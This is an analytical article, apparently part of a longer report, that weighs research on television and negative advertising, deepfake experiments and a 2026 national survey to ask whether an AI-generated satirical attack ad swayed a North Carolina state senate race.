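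Those voters already had strong opinions about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Far fewer people have strong opinions about a candidate for state senate, so an ad is more likely to change minds. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) compared results from 2000 to 2018 in places where one side had a larger advertising advantage with places where it had a smaller one, including neighbouring counties in different television markets. It found that advertising had much larger effects in races for offices such as governor, attorney general and state treasurer than in presidential races.

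The study did not cover state legislative races, which get even less attention. If the pattern continues further down the ballot, ads could matter a good deal in District 7. But the study measured one side's overall advantage in advertising. Lee and Bichler both had plenty of money, so their ads may have largely cancelled each other out.

The same researchers found that ads worked mainly by persuading people, not by getting a candidate's existing supporters to vote. Yet campaigns sometimes seem to aim for turnout. Bitzer wrote that Republicans were hoping attacks like Jennifer Balkcom's barn dance ad would motivate their base. About a week before the election, registered Republicans had cast only a quarter of the early and absentee ballots in her district, although they made up nearly a third of its voters. Lee's lines about "woke" liberals and socialists could have had a similar purpose,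 but he never said whom he was trying to reach.

The ad's timing is another reason to doubt that it decided the race, since any effect it had may have worn off before election day. In 2006, the re-election campaign of the Texas governor, Rick Perry, let researchers randomise when and where it ran about $2 million of television and radio advertising, and how heavily. Pollsters interviewed roughly 1,000 voters a day. Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw (2011) report in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* that the television ads had a strong effect on voting preferences, but that it faded quickly.

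Most people in District 7 voted at least seven weeks after Lee's ad appeared. Unless his committee kept showing it, any direct effect had probably worn off by then. The argument about the ad continued through the candidates' forum and the national coverage in September, and may have reminded voters of it.

### Evidence for a backlash

Attack ads can hurt the candidate who runs them, and the clearest recent evidence comes from Italy. In *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari (2023) ran a field experiment during a real mayoral campaign and a survey experiment with a fictional one. In the survey experiment, a negative ad did not hurt the incumbent it targeted but considerably hurt the candidate behind it. The main beneficiary was a third candidate who was not involved in the attack. The third candidate also gained in the field experiment.

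District 7 had no third candidate in 2026, so a backlash could have helped Bichler more directly than it would have helped Hill in 2024, when a Libertarian was also running.

Lee's ad was meant to be funny, which may have protected him from a backlash. *Are Political Attacks a Laughing Matter?* (Verhulsdonk, Nai and Karp, 2022) reported three experiments in the United States and the Netherlands. Attacks that made a joke at the opponent's expense were less likely to backfire than serious ones, especially if people found them amusing. The humour did not make the attacks less damaging to the target.

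The ad's slapstick may have been a sensible choice, at least for viewers who laughed. But nobody counted how many voters were amused and how many were outraged, and the people who wrote to WHQR about the ad probably aren't typical voters.

In their study of US Senate races, *Variability in Citizens' Reactions to Different Types of Negative Campaigns*, Fridkin and Kenney (2011) found that negative messages were most powerful when they were both uncivil and relevant to the job. Lee's ad was uncivil, but its most memorable part was about yoga, which has little to do with being a senator. Its claims about police funding and healthcare were more relevant but weakly supported.

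### Experiments with AI attack ads

Far fewer experiments have tested attack ads made with AI. Barari and colleagues tested whether people believed fake scandal videos, but not how viewers respond when they know an attack is fake.

The New York University experiment, in which AI disclaimers hurt the attacker, is closer to Lee's case. Despite its limits, it is the best evidence for a backlash against AI specifically.

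An older experiment supports the view that deepfakes can damage their targets. In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Dobber and colleagues (2021) made a deepfake of a Dutch Christian Democrat appearing to joke about the crucifixion and tested it on 278 people. Those who watched it thought worse of the politician than a control group did, though they generally did not think worse of his party.

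The Dutch video was meant to look real and showed a politician saying offensive things he had not said, which gave viewers a new but false reason to dislike him. Lee's ad was not meant to look real and included no fabricated offensive remarks, so viewers who understood the joke learned of nothing bad that Bichler had done. Any harm to her would have had to come from association, by making her seem faintly absurd.

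In an experiment that matched the District 7 dispute, researchers would show some people the AI-generated pose, others a drawing of the same pose, and others the narrator's claims with ordinary photographs. They would then ask everyone about both candidates, because the ad would fail if it lowered opinions of Lee more than opinions of Bichler. Without a comparison like this, researchers cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of ridicule.

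### Adrian Perkins's defeat in Shreveport

Adrian Perkins, a Democrat, thinks a labelled deepfake helped to beat him when he ran for re-election as mayor of Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2022. A rival political action committee attacked him in a satirical television commercial, which *'Congress is pathetic'* (Swenson, Merica and Burke, 2024) described as one of the first known uses of an AI deepfake in an American political race.

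The ad showed Perkins as a high school student in the principal's office. The principal scolded him for failing to keep communities safe and to create jobs. An actor played the student, and the ad's makers used AI to put Perkins's face on the actor's body. A label said they had used "deep learning computer technology".

Perkins told Swenson and colleagues that the ad was powerful and resonated with voters, and that it was one of many reasons he lost. "One hundred percent the deepfake ad affected our campaign," he said, explaining that he was in a local race with few resources. His small team had decided to ignore the ad and keep campaigning.

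Like Lee's ad, the ad against Perkins was labelled, placed a real politician in a comic scene, and was unlikely to convince anyone that the scene had happened. But Perkins was giving only his impression of the ad's effect. Losing candidates look for ways to explain their defeats, and he could not know how he would have done without the ad. He also saw it as a typical dirty trick at the time, and came to think it more significant after two years of rapid progress in AI.

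The ad against Perkins also attacked his record as mayor, so voters unhappy about crime or jobs could connect the joke to those concerns. The yoga scene had no connection to Bichler's record. Bichler was also much better placed to reply. Perkins said he lacked the money and staff to counter the ad, while Bichler was in the area's most expensive legislative race and several local news outlets covered her objections.

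If Bichler believed that Lee's ad helped her, her view would deserve the same caution, because a winner can easily think that voters shared her disgust.

### The Catawba College and YouGov survey

Americans say they dislike AI content that could mislead them, according to a survey reported by Bitzer. Catawba College and YouGov conducted the survey in September 2026, during the dispute over Lee's ad. Respondents came from across the United States, so the results don't describe voters in District 7 or even in North Carolina.

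In the survey, 78% of respondents were concerned about people using AI to spread misleading political content that looks real. Eighty-five percent supported labels on AI-generated political content, and the same share wanted to outlaw false depictions of candidates and election officials. Eighty-one percent favoured making social media platforms responsible for removing deceptive AI election content.

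If everyone answered both questions, at least 70% supported both the labels and the ban. The two are compatible, since a state could ban the worst deepfakes and label the rest. But the overlap suggests that people wanted rules in general and were not choosing between the options legislators argue about.

The survey did not ask about a labelled caricature. Someone could worry about misleading content that "looks real" and still think Lee's ad was harmless, because the pose does not look real. People who wanted to outlaw false depictions probably had convincing fakes in mind, and might have answered differently after watching the ad and reading its disclaimer. The survey also did not ask people to weigh the ban against free speech, which is the source of the legal difficulty.

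Voters can also dislike AI ads without changing their vote because of them. A Republican who wants AI ads banned may still prefer Lee's positions on taxes or schools. About two-thirds of the respondents were concerned about AI in the midterms, but fewer may be willing to vote against a candidate for using it.

Almost three-quarters of respondents also said they would worry that a realistic video of a candidate making a controversial statement could be fake, and 72% thought people would become less confident that election content was real. Elections can't measure this doubt, but a candidate who really did say something outrageous could benefit from it. Balkcom's unlabelled barn dance is a better example of what worried respondents than Lee's ad.

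When asked who should be mainly responsible for the rules, 36% of respondents chose the federal government and 11% chose state governments. So far, though, states have written most of them.

### Why campaigns pay for AI ads

Campaigns have spent money on AI-made ads despite uncertain results. Fortune reported in October 2026 that they had put $137 million into such ads. In *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, Brumfiel (2026) found many candidates using AI to improve their own image and make their opponents look bad, but wrote that it "remains unclear" whether this would bring out voters.

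Cost is one reason to make an attack ad with AI. To film the yoga ad, Lee's committee would have needed a studio, a crew, somebody who looked like Bichler, and an animator for the impossible pose. AI replaced all of these, which Bichler objected to on behalf of Wilmington's film workers. The saving applies only to production, because television stations charge for airtime regardless of how a campaign made its ad.

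The savings may matter most to candidates with little money. Glenn Cook, a Republican who ran for the Georgia legislature in 2024, hired a consultant to produce AI-written articles, pictures of residents who did not exist, and podcasts in a copy of his voice. He told Swenson and colleagues that this gave him more time to meet voters, and that he and his wife had knocked on 4,500 doors. His opponent accused him of hiding behind a robot. Local Republicans who spoke to the reporters were unsure what to think of the AI but said they cared more about the candidates' values and meeting them in person.

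AI also lets campaigns work quickly. Balkcom's ad cited a Breitbart article of 16 October about the 2019 festival, and Bitzer was analysing the finished commercial by 27 October. A crew could have filmed a barn dance in that time, but AI allowed the campaign to show Jamie Ager at one.

Free publicity is one attraction of AI attack ads, and the hardest to price. WHQR, WWAY, Port City Daily and the Associated Press all covered Lee's ad or the dispute over it, whereas an ordinary attack ad in a state senate race rarely gets national attention. But the coverage also gave Bichler space to respond, and WHQR reported that one of the ad's claims was probably false.
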